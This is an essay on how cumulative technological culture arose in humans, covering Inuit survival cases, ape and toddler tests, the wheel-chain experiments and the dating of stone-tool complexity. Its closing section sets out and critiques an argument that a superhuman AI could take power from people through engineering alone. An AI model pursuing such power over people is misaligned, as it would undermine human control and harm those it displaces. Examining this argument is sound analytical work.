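In the threshold model, a stalled technology starts to grow if a population either builds more on what it has or loses less of it. Cleverer individuals might do both, so crows, chimpanzees and handaxe makers may simply not have been clever enough. Whether this explanation is right depends partly on how humans got past the same point, which researchers dispute. Some think people succeed by copying know-how that they need not understand, while others think people succeed because they understand how things work, and that this understanding drives the improvements.

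The argument is hard to follow because it conflates three abilities: inventing, copying accurately, and understanding why a design works, so that one can predict what a change would do. A cook can have any one of these without the others. One cook follows her grandmother's cake recipe to the gram without knowing why the butter has to be soft. Another can explain what soft butter does but has never invented a cake. A third invents a new cake every week but can't reproduce the previous one.

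### Know-how that nobody needs to understand

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, ask readers to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where an Inuit people, the Netsilik, have lived for almost a thousand years. To get through the winter their way, a newcomer would need tailored caribou-skin clothes, five layers of footwear, a house of snow blocks, a stone lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon with a detachable head. The bow for hunting caribou would also be hard to work out. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from, and these are weaker when stretched than when squeezed. They strengthened the side of the bow that stretches by lashing a web of sinew to it, since they probably had no glue that would hold in the damp cold.

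Boyd and colleagues don't think anyone could work all this out alone. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but deny that this is enough to explain why humans can live almost anywhere.

They point to Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships and food for three years, and became stuck in the ice at King William Island. According to Boyd's *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

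Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik, but they did not work out how to live there in the two years or so they had. But Boyd and colleagues describe the region as unproductive even by Arctic standards, and its people as living in small groups, so a party of 129 might have gone hungry there even with Netsilik skills.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they already knew the place. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable people, and the survivors buried them with their belongings, as custom required. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and *leisters* (three-pronged fish spears) but couldn't make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, although the streams were full of fish, and their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once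 and their population grew again. They were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents, but had nobody to learn toolmaking from.

So people with modern minds can fail for decades to rebuild a technology, even when they know what it looked like and what it was for. Such failures don't show that the first kayak makers lacked understanding.

Boyd and colleagues also explain how a design could improve without anyone understanding it. If a bow is already fairly good, a small random change to its width or taper is about as likely to help as to harm, whereas a large one nearly always makes the bow worse. Bow makers who tinker will therefore sometimes find an improvement. Learners then copy whoever does best. A young man might see that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own and copy its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited, even though only the plaiting matters. If he copies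 the plaiting from one successful hunter and the shape from another, he may end up with a better bow than either, without inventing anything.

Reasoning can even do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough leaching and toasting make it edible, but incomplete processing can leave amounts of cyanide that are too small to taste and still cause illness in the long run. A thoughtful cook who tested a shortcut by tasting the result would wrongly conclude that the last steps were unnecessary.

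### Working out how things work

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives reasoning a much larger role. Except for fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved speed, armour or poison to protect itself. Other predators have to evolve better weapons, but humans can design a trap, or a way of removing a poison, within a lifetime, much faster than their prey can evolve a defence.

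His main example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters burn material from old termite nests at the mouth of a burrow because it gives off heavy smoke. They block the other exits where they see smoke coming out, then put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal. On one occasion they had dug several holes without finding the animal when one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot, dug where they heard it and found the armadillo.

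Pinker counts this as reasoning that hunters partly inherited and partly improvised. The story doesn't show whether the man inherited or improvised his use of the vine, since he may have seen his father do the same.

Both sides agree that people learn from one another, but they disagree about what that adds. Supporters of the cognitive niche say that copying saves effort, because people can use a discovery without each having to make it. Boyd and colleagues reply that if copying only saves effort, it can't make a population better adapted.

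Suppose foragers who find out for themselves where the food is collect 10 units a day but use up 2 in searching, which leaves 8. A forager who copies avoids the search, and does better than the rest while copiers are rare. But food moves around, and as copiers become more common, they more often copy other copiers whose information is out of date. Copying spreads until copiers also average 8, and the group is then no better off than before anyone copied.

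Boyd and colleagues argue that copying helps the whole population only if it also improves what people know. This can happen if individuals work things out when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't, if they add small improvements to what they copy, or if they choose successful people to learn from. The first two need some individual ability, so reasoning matters even in this account.

The neuropsychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues go further and argue that copying itself involves understanding. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that researchers have focused on social skills, such as teaching and imitation, and played down non-social ones. They stress *technical reasoning*, which uses mechanical knowledge gained from experience to reason about the physical world. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*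 describes learners as reconstructing a technique instead of copying it blindly. For example, someone who watches a friend tie a canoe to a roof rack needn't remember every turn of the rope if he understands that the rope has to stop the canoe sliding forwards.

If this is right, better understanding would also reduce copying errors, so cleverer toolmakers would have kept more of their improvements as well as making more.

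### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Giving humans and their closest relatives the same problems can show what sets humans apart. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on 16 tasks. Ten tasks tested understanding of space, quantities, and cause and effect. The other six tested learning from others, communicating with them, and judging what they were looking at or trying to do. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

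| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Telling useful tools from useless ones | 71 | 61 | 63 |

If humans were just generally more intelligent, the children should have been ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which let children learn everything else.

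The children did better than the chimpanzees in five of the six social tasks and three of the four tasks on cause and effect. The chimpanzees did better only in the cause-and-effect task that involved using a tool. The anthropologist Eli Elster, in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals*, overlooks the cause-and-effect results in describing the children as better only at social learning. Because of those results, Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans may specialise in grasping hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would favour the views of Pinker and Osiurak.

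The equal scores on physical tasks also come from toddlers and from chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Adult humans would do far better than either. Herrmann and colleagues attribute most of this later advantage to what children learn from their culture, but years of further brain development could also produce it, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Other researchers doubt that the tests are fair. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to comparing European children with captive apes raised without European styles of social interaction. Humans gave the tests and demonstrated the solutions, which might put apes off, though Herrmann and colleagues found no evidence in earlier studies that this mattered. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, four parrot species that had done well in other studies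 often scored no better than chance on a version of the same tests. So a low score may mean that the test is poorly suited to the animal.

Even an ape that can copy others may see no reason to. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, describe an experiment in which chimpanzees already had one way of solving a problem and then saw three others solve it differently. They kept to their own way even when the new one yielded more, while children switched. If everyone in a group learns the first solution to a problem and then stops learning, later improvements will not spread. A cleverer chimpanzee would improve its own tools, but the group's tools would stay the same. O'Madagain and Tomasello suggest that early handaxe makers had much the same habits and that deliberate teaching later allowed improvements to spread, but they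 have no direct evidence of how early handaxe makers learned.

### A wheel that got faster

In 2019 Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment to test whether a device can improve without its makers understanding it any better. They used a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could slide to any of 12 positions. French students had five attempts each to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel goes faster if the weights are close to the hub, because it is easier to spin. It also gets a better start if it is unbalanced in the right direction. The students were arranged in chains of five, and each student after the first saw the settings and speeds of the previous student's last two attempts.

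In 14 chains, the average wheel speed rose from 124 metres an hour on the first student's last attempt to 146 on the fifth student's. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which of each pair would win. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth 4.5, both somewhat better than guessing. The wheels therefore improved a good deal without any improvement in the students' understanding, as the test measured it.

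In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't make the wheels improve any faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both the weights' distance from the hub and the wheel's balance. Those who inherited a theory about only one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, partly because they tried a narrower range of settings.

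The students had useful intuitions, since they tended to try sensible settings from the start. They also got an exact speed after every attempt, while handaxe makers had no such feedback. The experiment shows that people with some understanding can improve a device without coming to understand it better, but it leaves open whether creatures with much less understanding could do the same.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel in Lyon, wrote two new tests of understanding with 24 questions each, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along the chains as the wheels got faster.

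*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the original test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed, but the written theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and people who wrote better theories tended to make faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare pictures of wheels, whereas they had practised building them.

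The criticism is fair, and it weakens the claim that understanding did not improve. But it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people further along a chain may have learned more about wheels from having better ones to look at. In Gothenburg everyone after the first person had also read the previous person's theory, so the theories may have improved partly by copying, as the wheels did.

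The three experiments provide little evidence about invention, because participants could only slide four weights the researchers had provided. They could not add a fifth or change the track. Högberg and colleagues similarly describe the task as ruling out bad settings rather than improving a technology.

### Bow makers and brain scans

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on how well people understand the tools they make comes from the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania who depend on bows for food. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (ASU News, 2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled Hadza bow makers about trade-offs in bow design and compared their answers with engineering research. The makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. The researchers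 found no good evidence that a few makers knew much more than the rest, or that older makers knew more than younger ones.

*Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, takes the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. The results do suggest this, but few supporters of the cognitive niche would insist on complete understanding. The absence of experts is a bigger problem for them. If a few people worked out why a good bow is good and everyone else learned it from them, we would expect to find such people among skilled makers. Interviews could miss them, though, because technical reasoning, in Osiurak's account, is largely non-verbal, and a maker might have a good feel for a trade-off that he can't describe. The people who developed the design long ago may also have understood it better than those who make it now.

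Brain imaging can avoid the problem of words. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) scanned people while they watched videos of somebody making a tool. One version showed the maker working, another showed him also pointing out the important parts, as a teacher would, and a third showed only the tool at three stages of its making. For comparison, participants watched somebody moving objects about.

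A region on the left side of the brain was more active when people watched the maker working or teaching than when they watched objects being moved. Earlier studies had linked this region to reasoning about tools. A second region linked to such reasoning was clearly more active only during the teaching videos. Teaching also activated an area on the right that helps people recognise when somebody means to communicate. Bluet and colleagues infer that learners reason about what they are watching, and that teachers help by directing learners' attention.

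This is only indirect support for Osiurak's view that people don't copy blindly. Activity in a region that is also used for reasoning doesn't prove that the viewers were reasoning, and Bluet and colleagues didn't test whether viewers with more activity understood the tool better. Their prediction also failed for the videos that showed only the stages. Working out from a tool's appearance how it was made should take the most reasoning, yet neither region was more active than in the comparison. The researchers suggest that a few seconds of video, with nothing to handle, was a poor imitation of the real task.

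An experiment with baskets fits the technical reasoning account better. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people made and improved baskets, some without learning from anyone, and attributes this to reasoning about cause and effect. It adds that such reasoning is less likely to be enough when it is harder to tell from a finished object how it was made. This fits the difficulty that novices have with handaxes, since understanding is much less able to replace a teacher for a finely thinned stone than for a simple basket.

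### What did crows, apes and handaxe makers lack?

The table shows what the evidence suggests about each group. The entries on the handaxe makers' understanding and copying are the least certain, because nobody can test those hominins.

| | Inventing | Understanding | Copying accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crows | Yes; some join rods that are too short | Some; they can plan several steps ahead | Roughly, for the size of a finished piece; little sign that they copy movements |
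| Chimpanzees | Yes, often | Some; about equal to toddlers on physical problems | Disputed; adults seldom take up a better method |
| Handaxe makers | Yes, but new techniques were rare | Probably a good deal; later makers prepared the edge before striking | Probably well enough to keep local habits for a few generations |

The last column may be a little unfair to apes. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* cites the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers expect proof that apes imitate or teach but take for granted that people do.

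Inventiveness was not the only thing holding chimpanzees back, because they lose most of what they invent. Slightly more inventive chimpanzees would probably lose most of the extra inventions too. The evidence from handaxes is mixed. Larger brains made no noticeable difference to quality after about a million years ago among the East African and Levantine handaxes that Muller and colleagues measured. But some later makers used harder techniques, such as preparing the edge before striking it. O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that late Acheulean toolmaking was too difficult to learn just by watching, and that its improvements built up over generations. Those changes could reflect abler toolmakers, better teaching or both. The basic handaxe may also have been good enough by then, in which case its sameness is a poor test of what cleverer hominins could do.

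It is harder to rule out that some inventions were beyond these animals altogether. Elster imagines chimpanzees gradually finding better stones for cracking nuts until they reach the limit of what a hand-held stone can do. The next step is to tie the stone to a stick, and as far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has understood what a handle would add. Without the idea of leverage, even chimpanzees that copied perfectly would not get past the best hand-held stone, because copying only preserves tools that already exist.

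Poor copying may itself result from limited ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, a 2026 modelling paper, finds that learning from others takes hold reliably only among learners of middling ability. Less able learners know too little to be worth copying, and more able ones have little need to copy because they can find out most things for themselves. If this holds for real animals, cleverer chimpanzees might have evolved to copy more, and the separate columns in the table would partly reflect a single cause.

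A species that was far better than others at inventing and understanding but poor at copying would settle the question, but none is known. The closest cases are Franklin's men and the Polar Inuit, people of normal human ability who were cut off from the know-how they needed. Both groups did badly, but the longer case lasted only about 40 years, and both groups still had a great deal of other inherited knowledge.

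Suppose an animal learns nothing from others, lives for 30 years and finds one improvement to its tools every ten years. It makes three improvements in its lifetime, and its young start again from nothing. An animal a hundred times as inventive would make 300 if later improvements were no harder to find than earlier ones. Its young would also start from nothing, so its tools would not improve from one generation to the next either. But 300 improvements within a single lifetime might be enough to transform how it lived. No crow, ape or hominin came close enough to that number to show whether they would be.

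## When did cumulative culture begin, and did dominance follow from it?

No crow, ape or early hominin is known to have transformed its way of life through its own inventions alone, so human technology probably grew because people kept improvements from one generation to the next. The best evidence indicates that this accumulation had begun by about 600,000 years ago. Human dominance came more than half a million years later, so accumulation can't fully explain it.

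### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, estimated how complex a stone tool can become if nobody builds on anyone else's work, then looked for when hominins' tools exceeded that level. They used 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

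They measure complexity in *procedural units*, the distinct steps in making a tool. Their list has 33, such as striking with a hard hammer, turning the stone, heating it to make it flake better, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. They used archaeologists' published descriptions to record which steps the toolmakers used. A repeated step counts once, so knocking off 50 flakes in the same way adds no more steps than knocking off two.

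The baseline comes from five technologies of living primates and five from flaking experiments, which Paige and Perreault (2023) list in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. One experiment used untrained flakers, and in the other an expert struck stones at random points. Chimpanzee nut cracking has two steps, using a hammer and using an anvil. Random flaking took up to five steps. The longest primate sequence is the one chimpanzees use to make and maintain a brush-tipped termite probe, which has six steps: fraying the stem, splitting it, separating the fibres, clipping it to length, stripping off the leaves, and later restoring the brush.

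| Period | Steps per tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 to 6 | Chimpanzee termite probe: 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 | Sharp flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old: 3 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Flakes from a prepared core at Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old: 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Handaxe from Boxgrove, about 500,000 years old: 9 |

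Paige and Perreault conclude that tools became significantly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthal tools took nine to 13 steps to make, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Cumulative culture may therefore go back to the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans.

### How firm is the date?

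The same method has given a date more than a million years earlier. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, compared 56 sequences with much the same baseline and concluded that hominins had passed it by about 1.8 million years ago. This conclusion relied on the seven-step sequence from Nyabusosi, which is one step longer than the termite probe. The 2024 paper dates when tools as a whole were clearly above the baseline. Both dates can be right, because a few toolmakers may have used long sequences well before most did.

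The early record is also thin. Paige had 12 sequences from before 800,000 years ago, about one for every 200,000 years, and 28 from the much shorter period between then and the end of the last ice age. A larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence, but sample size alone would not double the median, which rose from five steps to ten.

Other biases could affect Paige and Perreault's results. They note that archaeologists tend to describe the most advanced features of a collection, and that rare toolmaking steps may show up only in large collections. They also have no data from South America, West Africa or most of Asia. Paige's best estimates of when accumulation sped up fall within the last million years, but they are sensitive to errors in site ages and to the large number of recent sites.

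The six-step baseline could be too low, because a hominin had a lifetime to experiment, not the four hours given to the untrained flakers, and a lone inventor might have managed more steps. If the true limit were eight, the date when hominin tools passed it would move only to about 500,000 years ago, the age of the nine-step handaxes from Boxgrove. The baseline could also be too high, because the six steps for the termite probe combine everything that researchers saw in one population, and a single probe may not have gone through all of them. It may also already include some cumulative culture, if chimpanzees built up some of their tool sets over generations, as the genetic evidence suggests.

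A lower baseline could move the date back by more than a million years, while a moderately higher one would hardly change it. We can therefore be fairly confident that hominins had cumulative culture by 600,000 years ago, but much less confident that they lacked it before then. Paige and Perreault say "by at least" 600,000 years ago.

Stone suits such a long comparison because it lasts, it breaks in the same way everywhere, and people always used stone tools for much the same jobs, mainly cutting, scraping and piercing. But the longest primate sequence is for a plant stem, and any stems that early hominins worked have rotted. An australopith with a ten-step digging stick would therefore look simpler than a chimpanzee in this comparison. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets or wooden structures could be older than 600,000 years without leaving a trace. Paige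 and Perreault, quoted in ScienceAlert, agree that early cumulative culture may be "archaeologically invisible".

Counting steps also leaves out how the steps depend on one another, which Querbes and colleagues prefer to measure. In their example of striking off a single flake, Oldowan flaking has four nested levels of action. Late Acheulean flaking has six, because the toolmaker also prepares the edge and the blow succeeds only if the preparation was good. This measure also rises, though less dramatically than the number of steps.

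Even the weak definition of cumulative culture requires tools to work better over time, and neither measure shows that they did. A 2018 study that Paige cites comes closer, finding that hominins gradually got more cutting edge out of the same volume of stone.

### Did it start with the Oldowan?

Some archaeologists think cumulative culture began more than two million years ago. At Gona in Ethiopia, toolmakers at different sites flaked stone in different ways about 2.6 million years ago, and Dietrich Stout and colleagues attribute this to people copying local methods. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found that no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa is long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the skill.

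An unbroken record would also be expected if hominins kept reinventing the flake, which modern beginners can do in an afternoon. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* defends the view that each hominin could in principle work out how to make early stone tools alone, and that others influenced only how common the skill was. Even if toolmakers at Gona did copy one another, that would show culture but not accumulation. In Paige and Perreault's sample, stone tools continued to take two to four steps to make for the next 800,000 years.

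O'Madagain and Tomasello put the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. They rely on late Acheulean tools that are hard to learn by watching, including stone points fixed to shafts, whose makers had to prepare each part separately and then join them with an adhesive. Another team has also judged technologies by how much help a learner needs, and has applied this approach to much more than stone tools.

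### What would somebody have had to teach?

Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, listed 103 practices from the last 3.3 million years, including hafting, burial, beads, poison and seafaring. For each one, they judged the simplest method that would be enough to pass it on, from watching at a distance, through deliberate demonstration, to explaining something without doing it. They also asked whether learners could pick it up in one go or had to learn separate parts and combine them.

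They estimate that deliberate demonstration was the main requirement from about 2 million to 400,000 years ago, and that demonstration combined with explanation had become the main requirement by about 300,000 years ago. Learning in separate parts became the main pattern after about 75,000 years ago. They infer that people could explain things in some form, perhaps with gestures and simple speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that modern language emerged mainly between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

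Their dates allow a rough count of how quickly new practices appeared.

| Period | New practices on the list | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 600,000 years ago | 18 | 150,000 years |
| 600,000 to 100,000 years ago | 33 | 15,000 years |
| Since 100,000 years ago | 52 | under 2,000 years |

The pace of new practices rose roughly tenfold after 600,000 years ago, which agrees with the stone tool evidence, and by nearly as much again after 100,000 years ago. The size of these jumps depends on how one divides practices into types. Colagè and d'Errico's list includes 11 kinds of picture-making and six ways of counting or recording numbers, nearly all of them recent. They date a practice from when it appears consistently, not from early isolated finds, so some practices may be older than the list suggests.

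Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation could explain the pattern and found that how well a practice preserves hardly predicts its date. This makes the order of the practices on the list more credible, but the test can't cover practices that left no trace. The teaching requirements are also modern archaeologists' judgements. At least one specialist checked each practice, and the team changed 12 per cent of the scores as a result, mostly by a single point on a five-point scale. Agreement among specialists doesn't establish that a learner 400,000 years ago needed an explanation.

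### An innovation that came and went

Both studies average over continents, which can make accumulation look smoother than it was. Jaljulia, in central Israel, shows what accumulation could look like at a single site. Hominins returned to the riverbank there between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* (Rosenberg-Yefet, Agam and colleagues, 2025) examines about 65,000 pieces of flint from five areas of the site.

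The toolmakers there were using prepared cores similar to the later Levallois ones. These made up 11 per cent of the cores in the oldest area and 17 per cent in the youngest area the team could date. The toolmakers chose fine, even flint for prepared cores and coarser flint for handaxes. Meanwhile, their handaxes became less refined. Rosenberg-Yefet and colleagues think people were putting their effort into the new technique at the expense of the old one. If so, a study of handaxes alone would record a decline while toolmakers were developing a new technique.

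The same team had earlier presented some of the handaxes, which the makers had reused as prepared cores, as evidence of cumulative culture, but it is now more cautious. People lived at Qesem Cave, only about six kilometres away, during part of the same period. They made blades and thick scrapers there and used few prepared cores, if any. Prepared cores became common in the region only later. Some layers at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, an older site, have as large a share of prepared cores as the youngest area at Jaljulia.

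The inhabitants of Qesem may have known the technique and preferred another, or they may have had little contact with the people at Jaljulia. A useful method was available in one valley for some 200,000 years, and neighbours did not adopt it. Hominins could evidently accumulate improvements by then, but they did not do so steadily.

### Dominance came much later

Hominins spread widely with very simple tools. At Dmanisi in Georgia, fossils about 1.8 million years old were found with plain flakes and cores but no handaxes, and *Homo erectus* went on to reach China and Java. Most known tools of this period are within or barely above Paige and Perreault's baseline, although their sample includes nothing from East Asia.

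| Date | Spread, numbers or effect on other animals |
|---|---|
| About 1.8 million years ago | Hominins in Georgia |
| Well over 1 million years ago | *Homo erectus* in Java |
| About 870,000 years ago | Crossings to islands within sight of land |
| About 50,000 years ago | Voyages into the open ocean |
| 50,000 to 10,000 years ago | At least 97 of some 150 genera of large animals die out |
| About 12,000 years ago | 1 to 10 million people |
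| About 1800 | 1 billion people |
| 1850s | People and their domesticated mammals make up about half of all mammal mass |
| Today | Over 8 billion people, with a range of 132 million square kilometres; with their domesticated mammals, about 95 per cent of mammal mass |

The dates for sea travel come from Colagè and d'Errico. The count of extinctions among animals over 44 kilograms comes from a 2004 review by Anthony Barnosky and colleagues. They concluded that people contributed to the losses, but that in the northern continents hunting and a changing climate acted together. The population figure for 12,000 years ago is little more than an educated guess.

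If the extinctions are the first sign of human dominance on a world scale, dominance began about 550,000 years after stone tools clearly passed the baseline. Smaller effects may be much older, since the loss of carnivores in East Africa has been linked to early hominins with growing brains. But if hominins did cause that loss, they did so before there is good evidence of accumulation, so accumulation seems less necessary for that kind of influence.

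The delay was probably too long to be explained by slow, steady growth. In the threshold model, the technology of a population just above the threshold took off within 20,000 years. If steady growth took 550,000 years to multiply the number of improvements by 100, gains would have exceeded losses by only about one part in 6,000 in every generation. It is hard to see what would have kept gains and losses so nearly equal for so long. Hominins more likely reached a series of ceilings and lost many improvements on the way, as at Jaljulia.

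### Accumulating without a ceiling

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman pointed out in 2024 that other animals' cultures also change cumulatively and that some animals pass on traits very accurately, so neither ability can explain why human culture is so powerful. They argued that human culture is different because it is open-ended. Homing pigeons reach a limit once their route is straight, but people who have perfected a spear can go on to invent a spear-thrower, a bow, and a poison for the arrow. Morgan and Feldman suggested that other animals may be limited by how well they can hold in mind a long sequence of actions with goals inside goals.

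A gradual development of cumulative culture fits the delay before human dominance better than a single starting date does. Hominins 600,000 years ago may have accumulated improvements up to a higher ceiling than chimpanzees, and only much later gone beyond any fixed ceiling. Colagè and d'Errico link the growth of learning in separate parts, between about 200,000 and 75,000 years ago, to inventions that combined different natural phenomena. Derex distinguishes such inventions from refinements to a tool. Glues made with fire appear about 180,000 years ago, poison about 78,000, and the bow about 65,000. Poison and the bow came shortly before the great spread of modern humans and the loss of large animals.

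Open-endedness is hard to date, however. A record of continued improvement shows that people have not yet reached a limit, but not that no limit exists. A long plateau may mean only that nobody had found the next step. The reasoning may also be circular if the main evidence that human culture became open-ended is that humans went on to dominate.

### Was cumulative culture necessary, or enough?

A species can have a wide range without cumulative culture, as *Homo erectus* did with simple tools and the gray wolf does with none. But cumulative culture does seem to have been necessary for human dominance in its present form. People could not live all round the Arctic without tailored clothing, or feed 8 billion without farming, and nobody could invent either from scratch in a lifetime. Perreault's study of mammal ranges supports this, since people spread about 300 times faster than genetic evolution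 can explain.

Cumulative culture was not enough to produce dominance, at least within half a million years. Several other causes could explain the delay, although most of them work together with culture.

Cooperation lets a group kill or defend what one individual can't. Late Acheulean hominins in the Levant butchered elephants and probably hunted in groups, so cooperation was not new 50,000 years ago, though its scale may have been. Colagè and d'Errico date regular long-distance exchange of raw materials to about 300,000 years ago and of exotic goods to about 105,000 years ago, which suggests widening contact between groups.

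Language would help with both cooperation and teaching. Key describes evidence that it evolved together with toolmaking. Making Acheulean tools activates brain regions also used for language, and training in toolmaking changes connections in the brain. If modern language emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, that is much closer to the human expansion than 600,000 years ago is. But that date is partly inferred from the growing complexity of technology, so it isn't independent evidence that language drove that growth.

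A changing climate may have favoured learning. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, the climate began to swing more sharply over centuries and millennia, too fast for genetic evolution to keep up, and hominins could benefit because they already lived in large societies and had hands suited to toolmaking. The swings affected every species, so they explain little without these advantages. After the last ice age, a steadier climate made farming easier, and farming accounts for most of the later growth in population and livestock.

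Better weapons are one way accumulated culture could have produced dominance, so they are not really a rival explanation. A poisoned arrow requires accumulated knowledge, although a sharpened stick may not. Dominance may also have influenced accumulated culture. Rosenberg-Yefet and colleagues suggest that elephants became scarce in the Levant before toolmakers took up prepared cores in earnest, and that people needed lighter, sharper flakes to butcher smaller prey.

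Neanderthals are the best test of these explanations. They made tools with as many as 13 steps, hunted large animals together with spears, used fire, and lived through the same swings in climate. They ranged from western Europe to southern Siberia but never reached Australia or the Americas, and they died out about 40,000 years ago. Accumulated technology, cooperation, spears and a variable climate were therefore not enough for dominance, even together. Modern humans may have had larger networks of contacts, better language, newer weapons such as the bow, or simply more people, and archaeologists can't yet tell which made the difference.

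## What does the record imply for AI that would gain power by engineering alone?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that machines could take power from people just by being better engineers. They often compare this with the relationship between humans and chimpanzees. People largely decide where chimpanzees can live, without having to persuade them of anything. A machine that surpassed people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees might not have to persuade people either.

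Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the comparison between humans and chimpanzees in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, had argued in an essay that no AI could improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who calls superhuman intelligence impossible has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) predict that superintelligent machines would defeat humanity as easily as chess programs defeat the best players.

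The argument that engineering alone would be enough goes roughly like this:

1. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have no such power over humans.
2. Humans have this power because they are smarter, which makes them better at designing and making things. They did not get it by persuading or managing chimpanzees.
3. People could build AI that surpasses human engineers by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees.
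4. Such AI could make technology that people could neither match nor stop.
5. AI could therefore gain power over people by engineering alone, even if it were no better than they are at persuasion or management.

Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to illustrate how one side's technology can be beyond the other's understanding. Someone in 1517 who saw its design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure.

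The record of animals and early hominins bears mainly on the claim that humans dominate because they are smarter. In other species, greater intelligence often doesn't lead to dominance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post about the analogy, points out that lions and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, which are presumably smarter. At Gombe, the monkeys together outweigh the chimpanzees nearly 26 to one. Human dominance over chimpanzees is therefore a single case that doesn't follow a general rule. The post suggests that some qualitative difference separates humans from other animals, and that nobody knows whether a similar difference exists above the human level.

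Humans needed a great deal of social skill to teach one another, trade and hunt together, even though they needed none in dealing with chimpanzees. AI systems would need some equivalent way to work together and pass on what they learn.

### Did human power come from individual minds?

Chollet objected that human power comes from civilisation, not from individual brains. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet writes that a "smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He thinks most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so an AI with a superhuman brain would achieve little more than a clever person does and would be one contributor to civilisation among many. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world.

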